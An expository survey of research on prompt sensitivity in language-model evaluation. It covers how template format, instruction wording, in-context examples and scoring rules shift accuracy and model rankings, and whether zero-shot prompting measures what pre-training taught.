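Two random lists would share about three templates, an overlap of roughly 0.2. An overlap above 0.5 requires at least seven shared templates, and only a few pairs of models reached that on any of the four datasets. Overlap was low even between models in the same family, which have the same architecture and training data.

Changing the scoring rule also changed which templates performed best. For a single model, Voronov and colleagues compared the best templates under ordinary log-likelihood scoring, contextual calibration, and the reversed scoring rule that Min and colleagues also tried. The average overlap between two rules' best templates ranged from 0.23 to 0.54, depending on the dataset and the rules compared.

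The wording of the instruction seems to have a more consistent effect across models than formatting does. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *The ICL Consistency Test*, ran LLaMA and Alpaca models of four sizes on ANLI, a difficult three-way inference dataset. In a preliminary check of 15 instructions, mostly the same ones worked well on all eight models. Alpaca is LLaMA with further training, so results might be less consistent across unrelated models. But in the tests by Sclar and colleagues, the effects of formats were only weakly consistent even across closely related models, so the similarity between LLaMA and Alpaca is probably not the whole explanation. Some instructions may also be clearer than others, while it is harder to imagine a colon being clearer than a dash.

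Even so, when Weber, Bruni and Hupkes picked two instructions with similar average performance, which one was better still depended on the model. In a larger grid of 1,536 setups, Weber and colleagues found that taking the examples from a different task or giving them all the same label hurt larger models the most. The measured benefit of model size therefore depends on the examples in the prompt.

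The consistency test itself has 96 setups, such as two or five examples with one instruction or another, and applies each to the same 600 items. Since steady accuracy can hide changed answers, the test uses Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the model gives the same answer before and after a change, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The highest value for any model and any kind of change was 0.75. With three equally common answers, this means that about one answer in six changed in the steadiest case. The larger models' accuracy ranged from below chance to 67% across setups. Instruction-tuned models were more consistent than base models, and only among the tuned ones did consistency improve with size. These are models from 2023, and the results belong to that period.

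### When the ranking reverses

A low correlation between models matters most when it changes which model scores higher. To measure how often this happens, Sclar and colleagues took cases where one model beat another by at least 2 points with one format, then switched both to a different format and checked whether the model that had been behind now led by at least 2 points. It did in 14.1% of cases for Llama 2 13B and 70B, and in 14.0% for Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B. Both models always had the same format, so the reversals can't be explained by some formats being harder in general.

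In 76% of the reversals between the two Llama models, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items. Multiplied by the rate of reversals, this means that two evaluators who chose different formats could have reported significant and opposite results about 11% of the time. For Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B, both leads were significant in 47% of reversals, so this could have happened about 7% of the time.

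Sclar and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. A significant result is evidence that one model's lead would persist on new items with the same format, but it provides no evidence about other formats.

They ran the 70B model with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, which may have narrowed its lead over the 13B model and made reversals more common. The scoring rule may also have caused some reversals, since Hua and colleagues found that rankings were more stable when a model judged the full responses.

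### Reasoning models in 2026

Rankings of newer models still change with the prompt, though rankings by overall score change less. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) compared seven models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, with about 4 to 31 billion weights each. The tests were GSM8K, the easier problems from MATH, ARC-Challenge, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Each model got a zero-shot prompt, a version that added "Let's think step by step", and a few-shot version that also included three or four worked examples. The overall score is 40% GSM8K, 30% MATH, 20% ARC-Challenge and 10% TruthfulQA.

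The overall rankings in the zero-shot and few-shot conditions had a correlation of 0.93. The top two models swapped places, and so did the fourth and fifth. The correlation overstates how stable the ranking was, because the two Phi models came last with every prompt. This was at least partly because the scoring program often couldn't find their answers. On GSM8K, it found no answer in more than 95% of Phi-4-Reasoning's responses. Without the Phi models, the same two swaps give a correlation of 0.80.

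At the top of the ranking, Gemma 4 26B-A4B led the smaller Gemma 4 E4B by 2.5 points with zero-shot prompting and trailed it by 5.9 with few-shot prompting. The zero-shot lead was not statistically significant, so these results don't prove that the order reversed. But the gap changed by 8.4 points between the conditions, about 2.8 standard errors if the errors Manik and Wang report for the four scores are independent.

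Single benchmarks show larger changes. These are the accuracies on 500 GSM8K problems, in percent, for the five models that usually gave readable answers:

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 78.0 | 68.4 | −9.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 77.2 | 73.8 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.0 | 81.2 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 75.2 | 76.2 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 67.4 | 71.8 | +4.4 |

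The largest Gemma model fell from first place to fifth. It had been practically tied for first, but a drop of nearly 10 points is hard to explain by chance.

The table also gives a rough estimate of the interaction. The examples changed the five scores by an average of −0.7 points, so the shared effect was close to zero, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Each change is a difference between two scores and therefore contains two interaction terms, so the interaction is about $5.9/\sqrt{2} = 4.2$ points per score, or 3.7 after allowing for sampling error. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from five models and one pair of prompts, but it suggests that the 3 points in the worked case were not an exaggeration.

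The drop may have occurred because some of the largest Gemma model's responses were cut off before the final answer, rather than because examples made it worse at arithmetic. Manik and Wang limited every response to 512 tokens, and the model's average time per problem rose from 8.3 to 13.9 seconds, which suggests longer responses. Qwen3 8B took the same time in both conditions. If this explanation is right, the interaction arose because the same length limit affected only some of the models.

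A shared answer-format rule had an even larger effect. On ARC-Challenge, the step-by-step prompt also told models to return only a capital letter. The two larger Gemma models averaged 87% with this prompt, while Qwen3 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning averaged 29%. Manik and Wang then let the same four models write a few short steps before a final line with the letter, and the average across all four rose from 58% to 89%. Even if both Gemma models scored 100%, the other two averaged at least 79%, so the gap between the pairs shrank from 58 points to at most 21, even though all four models received identical prompts each time.

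The first version of Manik and Wang's TruthfulQA data mistakenly listed the correct answer as option A for every question. In the few-shot condition, Phi-4-Reasoning scored 100% and Gemma 4 26B-A4B scored 82%. After Manik and Wang shuffled the options and corrected the answer rules, the scores were 0.6% and 69.8%. Phi-4-Reasoning's new score mostly reflects missing answers, so neither of its scores is a good measure of its truthfulness. The first comparison was unfair even though both models received the same faulty prompts.

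### Unequal tuning

A prompt can favour one model by accident, but the distortion is worse if somebody chooses the prompt because it works well on that model.

Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on its own model, reports the best result, and compares it with a rival model's score on a single random prompt. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the worked case, and there is no shared prompt effect, two equally good models would appear 4.6 points apart on average.

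Giving the rival the winning prompt doesn't solve this. If there is no shared effect, a prompt that suits the developer's model is just a random prompt for the rival, and the expected gap is still 4.6 points. If the shared effect also had a standard deviation of 3 points, the rival would get part of the benefit, but the developer's model would still have an undeserved lead of 3.3 points. Voronov and colleagues similarly argue that testing a prompting method on several models with one format understates the method's performance on every model except the one the format was tuned for. Adding more benchmarks doesn't average out this error, because it always favours the model that the prompt or format was tuned for.

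Comparisons of prompting methods can go wrong in the same way. Voronov and colleagues retested two published techniques for choosing examples, each introduced with its own single template. Across ten random templates, one technique usually raised average accuracy but remained very sensitive to the template, and the other did worse than picking examples at random. Their setup differed from the original ones, so this isn't a strict replication, but it does show that a gain measured on one template may be partly due to that template.

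Developers need labelled data to find the best prompt, but they usually don't count that data when they report few-shot scores. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this tuned few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a handful of examples but the evaluator has used many more to choose its wording. In true few-shot learning, the evaluator has only those few examples. Perez et al. argue that tuned few-shot results should be compared with those of methods that train on the same total amount of labelled data.

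They tested how much this matters on the 41 kinds of fact in LAMA, using five examples per task and about twelve wordings for each kind, such as different ways to ask for a person's birthplace. The nine models ranged from a small version of GPT-2, with 82 million weights, to GPT-3 175B.

One way to choose a wording $f$ from five examples is cross-validation. The evaluator puts four of the examples in the prompt, records the probability that the model gives to the answer of the fifth, and repeats this with each example left out in turn:

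$$\mathrm{CV}(f) = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, E_{-i}, f).$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and answer of the example left out, and $E_{-i}$ is the set of the other four. The method picks the wording with the lowest value. Perez, Kiela and Cho averaged this value over all 120 orders of the examples so that the choice wouldn't depend on one lucky order. They also tried minimum description length, a criterion in which the model predicts each example from only the ones before it.

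Both criteria did slightly better than a random choice. The wordings chosen with them closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average wording and the best one, and scored 5 to 7 points below the best. For most model sizes, the wording chosen by cross-validation beat the average wording only about 56% of the time. About 27% of the time, it lowered accuracy by around 13%. Some of the shortfall may be luck, because the researchers apparently used the same 120 test items to identify the best wording and to score it.

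Choosing a good prompt was no easier for larger models. On GPT-3 175B, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. In one case out of twenty, the wording it chose did about 40% worse than the average wording. Perez and colleagues suggest that choosing reliably may require more examples for larger models.

A smaller model often beat a larger one when the researchers chose the smaller model's prompt wording using held-out data and the larger model's using only the five examples. A reader who saw only the two few-shot scores would have credited the smaller model with an advantage that came from the extra labels in the held-out data. The same problem can distort comparisons of fine-tuned models. When Perez and colleagues used only the few given examples to choose the training settings of ADAPET, a leading few-shot fine-tuning method of the time, its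 performance fell by 2% to 10% across eight tasks.

Tuning each model's prompt equally on the given examples would remove the bias in favour of one side. But the chosen wording is only slightly better than a random one, so how well each prompt suits its model would still depend largely on chance, and most of the interaction between prompt and model would still affect the comparison.

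## What zero-shot prompting removes and what variation remains

Zero-shot prompting removes the choice of examples and leaves only the choice of format and scoring rule. It doesn't guarantee steadier scores, because the format can matter more when a prompt has no examples.

### What goes away with the examples

An evaluator who chooses and orders four examples from a pool of 100 has about 94 million possible prompts in each format, compared with one if the prompt has no examples. Zero-shot prompting also removes some format choices, such as the character between examples, which changed MMLU scores by up to 46 points in tests by Su and colleagues.

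The number of possible prompts exaggerates the benefit of zero-shot prompting, since having more prompts need not make scores vary more. GPT-3 2.7B's accuracy varied by 39 points across just 24 orders of the examples, while a steadier model could score within a few points across millions of prompts. Zero-shot prompting also leaves some variation in the prompt, because each format gives a different prompt and an instruction can be worded in unlimited ways.

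An evaluator needs no labelled data to build a zero-shot prompt, though scoring the test items still requires their answers. If a new task has few labelled cases, the evaluator can use all of them as test items instead of setting some aside as examples. Nobody can raise a model's score by picking examples that suit it. Zero-shot prompting also removes the source of majority label bias and recency bias, because the prompt has no solved cases whose labels the model could repeat. Common token bias remains, and an instruction that offers "Positive or Negative" still lists the labels in some order.

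Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) mention in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* that zero-shot prompting needs no labelled examples, avoids the complexity of fine-tuning and deploying a model, and tests generalization to unseen tasks. The last reason is about what the test measures, not how stable it is. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) left out examples in *The language of prompting* to isolate the effect of the instruction, and did not tune prompts on examples because this would have added another source of variance.

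### Zero-shot prompts can still favour a model

Wang and colleagues trained several kinds of model on the same 168 billion tokens and compared them on two zero-shot benchmarks. The first, T0-Eval, has several prompts per task, which volunteers wrote to be natural and varied. The researchers scored each task by the median accuracy over its prompts and also reported the spread. The second, EAI-Eval, has one prompt per task, modelled on the prompts Brown and colleagues tuned by hand for GPT-3.

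These are the average accuracies after pre-training, in percent. A causal decoder is a left-to-right model like GPT-3. A non-causal decoder can use text in both directions within the prompt, and an encoder-decoder processes the prompt in a separate part of the model.

| Benchmark | Causal decoder | Non-causal decoder | Encoder-decoder | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAI-Eval, one prompt per task | 44.2 | 43.5 | 39.9 | 32.9 |
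| T0-Eval, median over prompts | 42.4 | 41.8 | 41.7 | 41.7 |

On T0-Eval, all three architectures scored within a point of random guessing, so the results barely distinguished them. On the tasks shared by both benchmarks, the prompt tuned for GPT-3 beat the average T0 prompt for every model and was usually about as good as the best T0 prompt. Its advantage was largest for causal decoders without further training, the same kind of model as GPT-3. An evaluator who reuses a published zero-shot prompt may therefore be using one that someone else has already tuned.

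The tuning doesn't seem to explain the ranking in this case. Wang and colleagues compared two groups of tasks, using the GPT-3 prompts throughout, and found that the decoders' stronger results on EAI-Eval came mainly from particular tasks.

### Small changes in wording

Even a very large base model can respond differently to similar questions. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, gave OPT 175B, an open model about the size of GPT-3, several zero-shot prompts for sorting AG News stories by topic:

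| Accuracy | Question after the story |
|---|---|
| 71.2% | "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" |
| 68.2% | "What is the best way to describe this article?" |
| 52.4% | "What is this article about?" |
| 40.9% | "What is this piece of news regarding?" |

Every prompt also listed the possible topics. The first question may work better because it asks for a label, while a natural answer to the last would be a description of the story.

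Leidinger and colleagues made smaller changes. They wrote 550 prompts, varying one grammatical property at a time, such as tense or modal verb, and tested five models with 1.3 or 30 billion weights. On SST-2, OPT 30B averaged 82.3% with prompts like "May you find this movie review positive?" and 66.0% with "might" in place of "may", though the two wordings are about equally unnatural.

Instruction tuning helped on that dataset. The tuned version of the same model, OPT-IML 30B, scored between 92% and 93% with all seven modal verbs. But its score on IMDB, another set of film reviews, still varied with the tense of the question, from 90% in the present to 96% in the past or future, even though its training had included IMDB. Leidinger and colleagues also found that prompts transferred poorly between models, so even when every model gets the same zero-shot prompt, how the models compare depends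 partly on which prompt is used.

Recent models are still sensitive to wording. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models from two families and found that a single template was rarely the best or the worst for every test item. On average, 54% of the variability on individual items came from how particular templates combined with particular items. Such variation can largely cancel out in average accuracy, as it did in the tests by Hua and colleagues.

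### Instructions a model has not seen

Instruction-tuned models are trained on many written instructions, but an evaluator with a new task will usually write a new one. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) measured how much performance drops as a result. They had 36 graduate students in language processing write 319 instructions for MMLU and for 18 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of tests. On MMLU and 14 of the BIG-bench tasks, they compared the new instructions with ones from each model's training collection.

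The table gives average accuracy and the standard deviation across instructions, in points:

| Model | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new | Deviation, familiar | Deviation, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | 2.3 | 4.9 |

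(The last figure for Alpaca 13B is the mean of its four task groups, because the original figure of 14.0 seems to be a misprint.) Accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 points, less than the "over five points" that Sun and colleagues state in their text. The deviation at least doubled for four of the five models.

The losses varied widely. On MMLU, new instructions lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points, and T0++ gained slightly. On classification with more than two classes, both Alpaca models lost 14 points or more. Sun and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell less on MMLU because its new instructions resembled the familiar ones, and the internal representations of the two were indeed closer on MMLU than on BIG-bench. If they are right, wording will matter most on unusual tasks, which have no standard instruction.

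They also gave Flan-T5 11B familiar instructions that belonged to a completely different task but asked for the same form of answer. Averaged across seven BIG-bench datasets, accuracy was higher with these wrong instructions than with correct new ones. The gap between familiar and new instructions was no smaller in larger Flan-T5 models, up to 11 billion weights. All of these models are from 2023 or earlier, but they illustrate a general problem for comparisons. If two developers used different instruction collections, the evaluator's wording may resemble one collection more closely than the other.

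### Wording matters less once there are examples

Sun and colleagues cite a study by Gu and colleagues in which an instruction-tuned model coped well with altered instructions when the prompt included examples, but was quite sensitive to the changes when it didn't. Ajith, Pan and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *InstructEval*, which tested 13 open models with 1.1 to 20 billion parameters. They compared seven approaches to the instruction, including omitting it, using a generic line such as "Complete the following task:", taking a hand-written one from a public collection, and generating one automatically.

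For each model and task, they calculated how far each method's accuracy was above or below the average of all the methods, as a percentage of that average. They then averaged these percentages across models. The table shows the gap between the best and worst methods:

| Task type | Under 6B, zero-shot | Under 6B, few-shot | 6B or more, zero-shot | 6B or more, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 5.9 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 2.9 |
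| Multiple choice | 4.6 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| Open questions | 40.9 | 1.2 | 25.9 | 1.1 |

Adding examples made the instruction matter less in five of the six comparisons, the exception being classification with the smaller models. Part of the zero-shot gaps on open questions comes from prompts with no instruction, but without those prompts the gaps would still be 33% and 21%.

The choice and order of examples also affected accuracy. Ajith and colleagues tried 16 random selections of examples and 16 random orders. Depending on the task and the kind of instruction, accuracy had an average standard deviation of 2.2 to 8.3 points across selections and 1.1 to 6.3 points across orders. These figures aren't directly comparable to those in the table, which are gaps between methods, expressed as percentages of an average.

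### What the interaction study measured

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence that examples reduce sensitivity to format, in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They examined how combinations of words in a question contribute to the final answer, not just the answer itself.

Their starting point is the model's score for the correct answer,

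$$v = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of that answer. They replace words in the question and its options with a mask and record how $v$ changes. For two words, the interaction is

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

Suppose a question asks which animal does not lay eggs. If $v$ is 3.0 with both "not" and "eggs" visible, 0.5 with only "not", 1.0 with only "eggs" and 0 with neither, the interaction is 1.5. The two words together add 1.5 more to the score than they add separately. For any set of words $S$, the same calculation is

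$$I_S = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(x_L),$$

where $x_L$ is the input with only the words in $L$ left visible. Qin and colleagues also use a second type of interaction, which takes effect when any one of its words is present. Together, the interactions add up exactly to the model's score.

They then repeat the calculation with a different template around the same question. If a strong interaction has the value $a$ with one template and $b$ with the other, its relative change is

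$$\frac{|a-b|}{(|a|+|b|)/2}.$$

This value is 0 if the interaction stays the same, 0.67 if it halves, and always 2, the maximum, if it changes sign. The model's interaction-based prompt sensitivity (IPS) is the average of this value over all strong interactions, test items and pairs of templates.

Qin and colleagues calculated IPS for 50 open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM families, with up to 72 billion weights. The questions came from ARC and MMLU, and the five templates differed only in details such as "Answers:" versus "ANSWERS::". IPS was high for a scale that ends at 2, ranging from 1.27 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 72B to 1.75 for the base model Mistral 7B. Even when a model gave the same answer with two templates, most of its strong interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

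Instruction-tuned models were usually less sensitive than base models, and larger models less sensitive than smaller ones. Adding examples substantially reduced IPS in every model tested with them. In most of these models, the first example reduced it more than the second or third did. The reduction was largest for interactions between few words. Qin and colleagues found the same pattern on open-ended tasks with paraphrased instructions, although they ran those tests mainly on Llama 2 models.

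Their explanation is that even one example makes the task clear enough for the model to ignore superficial differences in the template. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that examples help by showing the form of the input and the possible answers. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, each example used the same template as the test item, so a model given a test item with "ANSWER::" had already seen it followed by a single letter.

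The first example may not account for the whole drop in sensitivity, however. The few-shot prompts that Qin and colleagues print begin with an instruction to choose the best answer and give only its letter. Their zero-shot templates lack this instruction, so the drop from zero to one example combines the effects of the example and the instruction. They also ran this test on the pair of templates with the highest zero-shot sensitivity. Picking the most extreme of ten pairs tends to overstate the zero-shot sensitivity, so the measured drop may be somewhat too large.

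The result is also consistent with that of Sclar and colleagues, who found that the spread between formats persisted with more examples. They compared one example with five, so they did not test the effect of going from zero examples to one, where Qin and colleagues saw most of the change.

### Which total is smaller

Qin and colleagues used the same examples, in the same order, with both templates, so they measured how much examples reduce sensitivity to format but not how much variation the examples add. IPS tends to be lower in models that give more consistent answers, but it isn't measured in accuracy points, so a fall in IPS can't be converted into a specific fall in the variation of scores.

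Both effects fit into one comparison. Let $\sigma_0$ be the standard deviation of zero-shot accuracy across formats. With $k$ examples in the prompt, let $\sigma_k$ be the deviation across formats after averaging over example sets and orders, and let $\tau_k^2$ be the average variance that the choice and order of examples produce within a format. By the law of total variance, few-shot scores vary less overall if

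$$\sigma_k^2 + \tau_k^2 < \sigma_0^2.$$

For instance, if examples reduce the standard deviation across formats from 5 points to 3, few-shot prompting is steadier as long as the examples add a standard deviation of less than 4 points.

Li and colleagues report average selection and order sensitivities of 2.3 and 2.0 points for recent small and mid-sized models. Because the two measures overlap, the combined deviation is probably between 2.3 and 3.0 points, which gives a rough idea of $\tau_k$. If we assume that examples halve the deviation across formats, few-shot prompting would be steadier only when the zero-shot deviation is more than about 2.7 to 3.5 points. The 5-point deviations that Sun and colleagues found with new instructions are above this threshold, while Gemma 2's deviation of 0.5 points on ARC-Challenge, when a judge read its answers, is far below it.

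To settle the question for a given model, an evaluator would have to score the same test items by the same rule under both conditions. Ten formats would require ten zero-shot runs. Combining each format with ten ordered sets of examples would require another 100, plus repeats if the model samples its answers. Ajith and colleagues varied everything this requires but did not report the two totals in comparable units. The comparison should also include average accuracy, because zero-shot accuracy is often lower and a model that is guessing can look stable.

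The reliability of a comparison between two models depends on how much the difference between their scores varies across prompts, because prompt effects that both models share cancel out. The prompting condition in which each model's own score varies less is therefore not necessarily better for ranking them.

### Choosing a wording without labels

Zero-shot prompting still requires the evaluator to choose a wording, and the usual way is to try several on labelled data, which gives up one of its main advantages. Two papers from 2022 propose using perplexity instead, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, it is

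$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} \log P(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Gonen and colleagues suspected that a wording works better if the training data contained similar text, and that low perplexity is a sign of this.

The SPELL method starts with a few hand-written prompts. GPT-3 paraphrases them, and a translation model translates the paraphrases into other languages and back, until there are about 100 prompts. The evaluator attaches each prompt to a sample of the task's inputs, without answers, and picks the prompts with the lowest average perplexity. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 for BLOOM.

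The relationship between a prompt's perplexity and its accuracy was strong on some tasks and weak or absent on others. With OPT 175B, the rank correlation was −0.81 on AG News, so prompts with lower perplexity were clearly more accurate. It was −0.02 on a test of grammaticality and about +0.2 on IMDB and a set of offensive tweets, where prompts with higher perplexity did slightly better.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues developed a similar method, Perplection, in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022). For each template, it inserts each label word in turn and averages the perplexities of the resulting texts, then chooses the template with the lowest average. They tested it mainly on Chinese text with BERT-type models, which fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text. With one of these models and hand-written templates, Perplection beat choosing a template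 at random on all eight datasets. On shopping reviews, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 85.1%. On four datasets analyzed more closely, it picked the best template only about 10% of the time, but the second-best about 60% of the time.

Perplexity tends to be lower for longer texts, so Lu and colleagues had to write templates of similar length. The method also worked less well with automatically generated templates, which were so alike that their perplexities hardly differed.

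Later tests were less favourable. Leidinger and colleagues found no general relationship between perplexity and accuracy, even though they used OPT models, as Gonen and colleagues had. This may be because the prompts Leidinger and colleagues used differed only in small grammatical details, while a pool of 100 paraphrases includes some awkward wordings that perplexity can help exclude. But when Ajith and colleagues applied SPELL to a large pool of paraphrases, its zero-shot accuracy was above average on only four of nine tasks.

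Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it. An evaluator comparing several models can choose the wording with the lowest perplexity for each one. This applies the same rule to all of them without using labels, but the models then answer different prompts. Giving every model the wording with the lowest perplexity on one of them could favour that model. The evaluator can't calculate perplexity for commercial models that don't reveal token probabilities.

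## Zero-shot prompting as a test of what pre-training taught

A second argument for zero-shot prompting would hold even if the order and format of examples had no effect on scores. A few-shot score combines what a model learned in training with what it takes from the examples, and the score alone doesn't show how much comes from each. Suppose two models both score 85% on a new task with eight examples, but without examples one scores 83% and the other 55%. Their few-shot scores alone don't show that the second model depends far more on the examples.

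In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) used zero-shot prompts to assess a model's knowledge from training "rather than its ability to adapt to the task using in-context learning". They reasoned that understanding context is part of knowing a language, so a model shouldn't need examples to do it. They tested seven instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on idioms, metaphors and similar expressions. From the probabilities each model gave to the words of the input, they tried to predict its errors.

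A zero-shot score reflects what a model learned in pre-training only if the model can give a usable answer. Mi and colleagues also tested some SmolLM models with fewer than 2 billion weights, all of which got every item wrong. Guessing whether a phrase is literal or figurative would be right about half the time, so these models probably failed to give usable answers, whatever they knew about idioms.

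### Twenty models, with and without examples

All seven models in the main experiment had further training after pre-training, so their scores reflect both stages. An evaluator needs base models to isolate the effect of pre-training. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) used base models in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* to study emergent abilities, which large models have and smaller ones lack, even though nobody trained the models specifically for them.

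Lu and colleagues compare examples in a prompt to a small amount of training. On their project page, they give the case of a model trained on a sentence-inference dataset. Doing well on sentence inference wouldn't show that this model has a general ability to reason. By the same logic, they argue, success with examples shows what a model can do when shown how, not what it is inherently capable of.

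The study covered eleven base models and nine instruction-tuned ones, with 60 million to 175 billion parameters. It used 22 tasks: 14 from BIG-bench that earlier work had called emergent, seven others from BIG-bench, and the GSM8K mathematics problems. Prompts contained either no examples or five. The Falcon and LLaMA models ran on only four of the tasks, so the comparison across all 22 relies on the GPT and T5 families.

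In early trials, the base models often continued ordinary question prompts with more answer options or new questions. Lu and colleagues therefore rewrote each prompt as an unfinished sentence that listed the possible answers and ended with "but the correct answer is". For most tasks, they counted a response as correct if its meaning was closer to the right option than to any other. They required an exact match for tasks whose answers were numbers or coded strings.

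Lu and colleagues counted an ability as emergent if the largest model beat random guessing and its score could not be predicted from those of smaller models. Without examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model beat guessing on 13 of the 22 tasks. On nine of these, the result was predictable from smaller models' scores. On two more, the gain over guessing was under 5 points, which they set aside as marginal. Of the remaining two tasks, one requires recall of Hindu mythology and the other tests grammar using nonsense words, and neither needs reasoning. The same set-up reproduced the earlier findings of emergence when it included instruction-tuned models and examples, so it could detect emergence.

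This result doesn't show that the base model couldn't reason. An ability that improves steadily with size is predictable, so it doesn't count as emergent, however useful it becomes. Performance on Commonsense QA improved in this way. GPT-3 clearly beat guessing on it, although by the researchers' count a model could answer only three of 50 sampled questions from memory.

### Whether the base model understood the request

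A low zero-shot score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that it didn't recognise the task. Lu and colleagues considered this, and one of them marked 50 base-model responses per task by hand. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Task | Guessing | Similarity scoring | Marked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu knowledge | 25 | 52 | 54 |
| Nonsense words grammar | 24 | 34 | 22 |
| Commonsense QA | 20 | 36 | 54 |
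| Analytic entailment | 48 | 48 | 14 |
| Implicatures | 48 | 58 | 6 |

They found the marks reassuring, because similarity scoring usually overstated accuracy and so was unlikely to hide an emergent ability. The marks also weaken one of the two positive findings, because hand-marked accuracy on nonsense words was no better than guessing. That leaves Hindu knowledge as the only clear case, though a sample of 50 is small.

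The last two rows suggest a more serious problem. Both tasks have two possible answers, so a model that always picked one at random would be right about half the time. If the model was guessing whenever it picked one, 6% accuracy means it gave a recognisable answer to only about one question in eight. Similarity scoring matched the other responses to whichever option was nearest. Lu and colleagues say that the base models could interpret the tasks, and point out that they answered "yes" or "no" on a test of causal judgement. The scores on Implicatures are hard to reconcile with that claim, though it may be true of causal judgement.

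The prompt format also affected which abilities the model seemed to have. In a second format, each option had a letter, and the model had to answer with a letter. GPT-3 beat guessing on seven tasks in this format, compared with 13 in the first. Physical intuition had improved predictably with model size in the first format, but in the second it was the only task with a notable and unpredictable gain. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so at least one format failed to measure what pre-training had taught the model.

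An earlier experiment on translation shows how much a zero-shot prompt can understate. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3 models translate from French to English, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the scores for Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models:

| Format | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
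|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" before the sentences | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

Ten examples raised the score by 9 points in the original format, but in the simpler format the model did as well with no examples as with ten. With one example, the score fell because the model sometimes treated the example as part of a continuing story. Ten sentence pairs could hardly have taught the model French, and Reynolds and McDonell conclude that examples often help a model locate a task it has already learned.

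In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) studied function vectors in newer models. Function vectors are patterns of internal activity that make a model perform a task. To build one, they averaged each attention head's output over prompts on which the model succeeded, then added together the averages from the 20 heads whose average output most increased the probability of the right answer after an uninformative prompt. Inserting this sum partway through the model can make it perform the task, such as naming a country's capital, with no instruction or examples in the prompt.

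Vectors taken from instruction-tuned models also worked in the corresponding base models. So the base models already had much of the ability needed for these simple tasks, but lacked a signal of which task to do. A single vector for a whole task can't contain the capital of every country, though it might carry some information about the answers.

### The theory of implicit in-context learning

When the prompt contains no examples, instruction-tuned models do much better than base models, which seems to contradict the claim that the ability comes from examples. Lu and colleagues try to explain this with a theory they call implicit in-context learning. They propose that instruction tuning teaches a model to convert an instruction into the form that in-context learning needs, so the model solves the task with the same mechanism it would apply to examples.

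Their project page illustrates this with a multiplication problem. A model asked for the product of two large numbers would behave as if the prompt had first listed other products with their answers. Lu and colleagues say this is a simplification and that they don't claim models carry out the conversion explicitly. They leave the mechanism to later work.

Lu and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of two models. Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with 770 million weights, got no examples, while GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion weights, got five. The two differed on only five of 21 tasks. Lu and colleagues reasoned that they would solve largely different tasks if instruction tuning gave models something fundamentally different from in-context learning. Flan-T5-large also agreed with much larger instruction-tuned GPT-3 models on 16 of 22 tasks when neither got examples.

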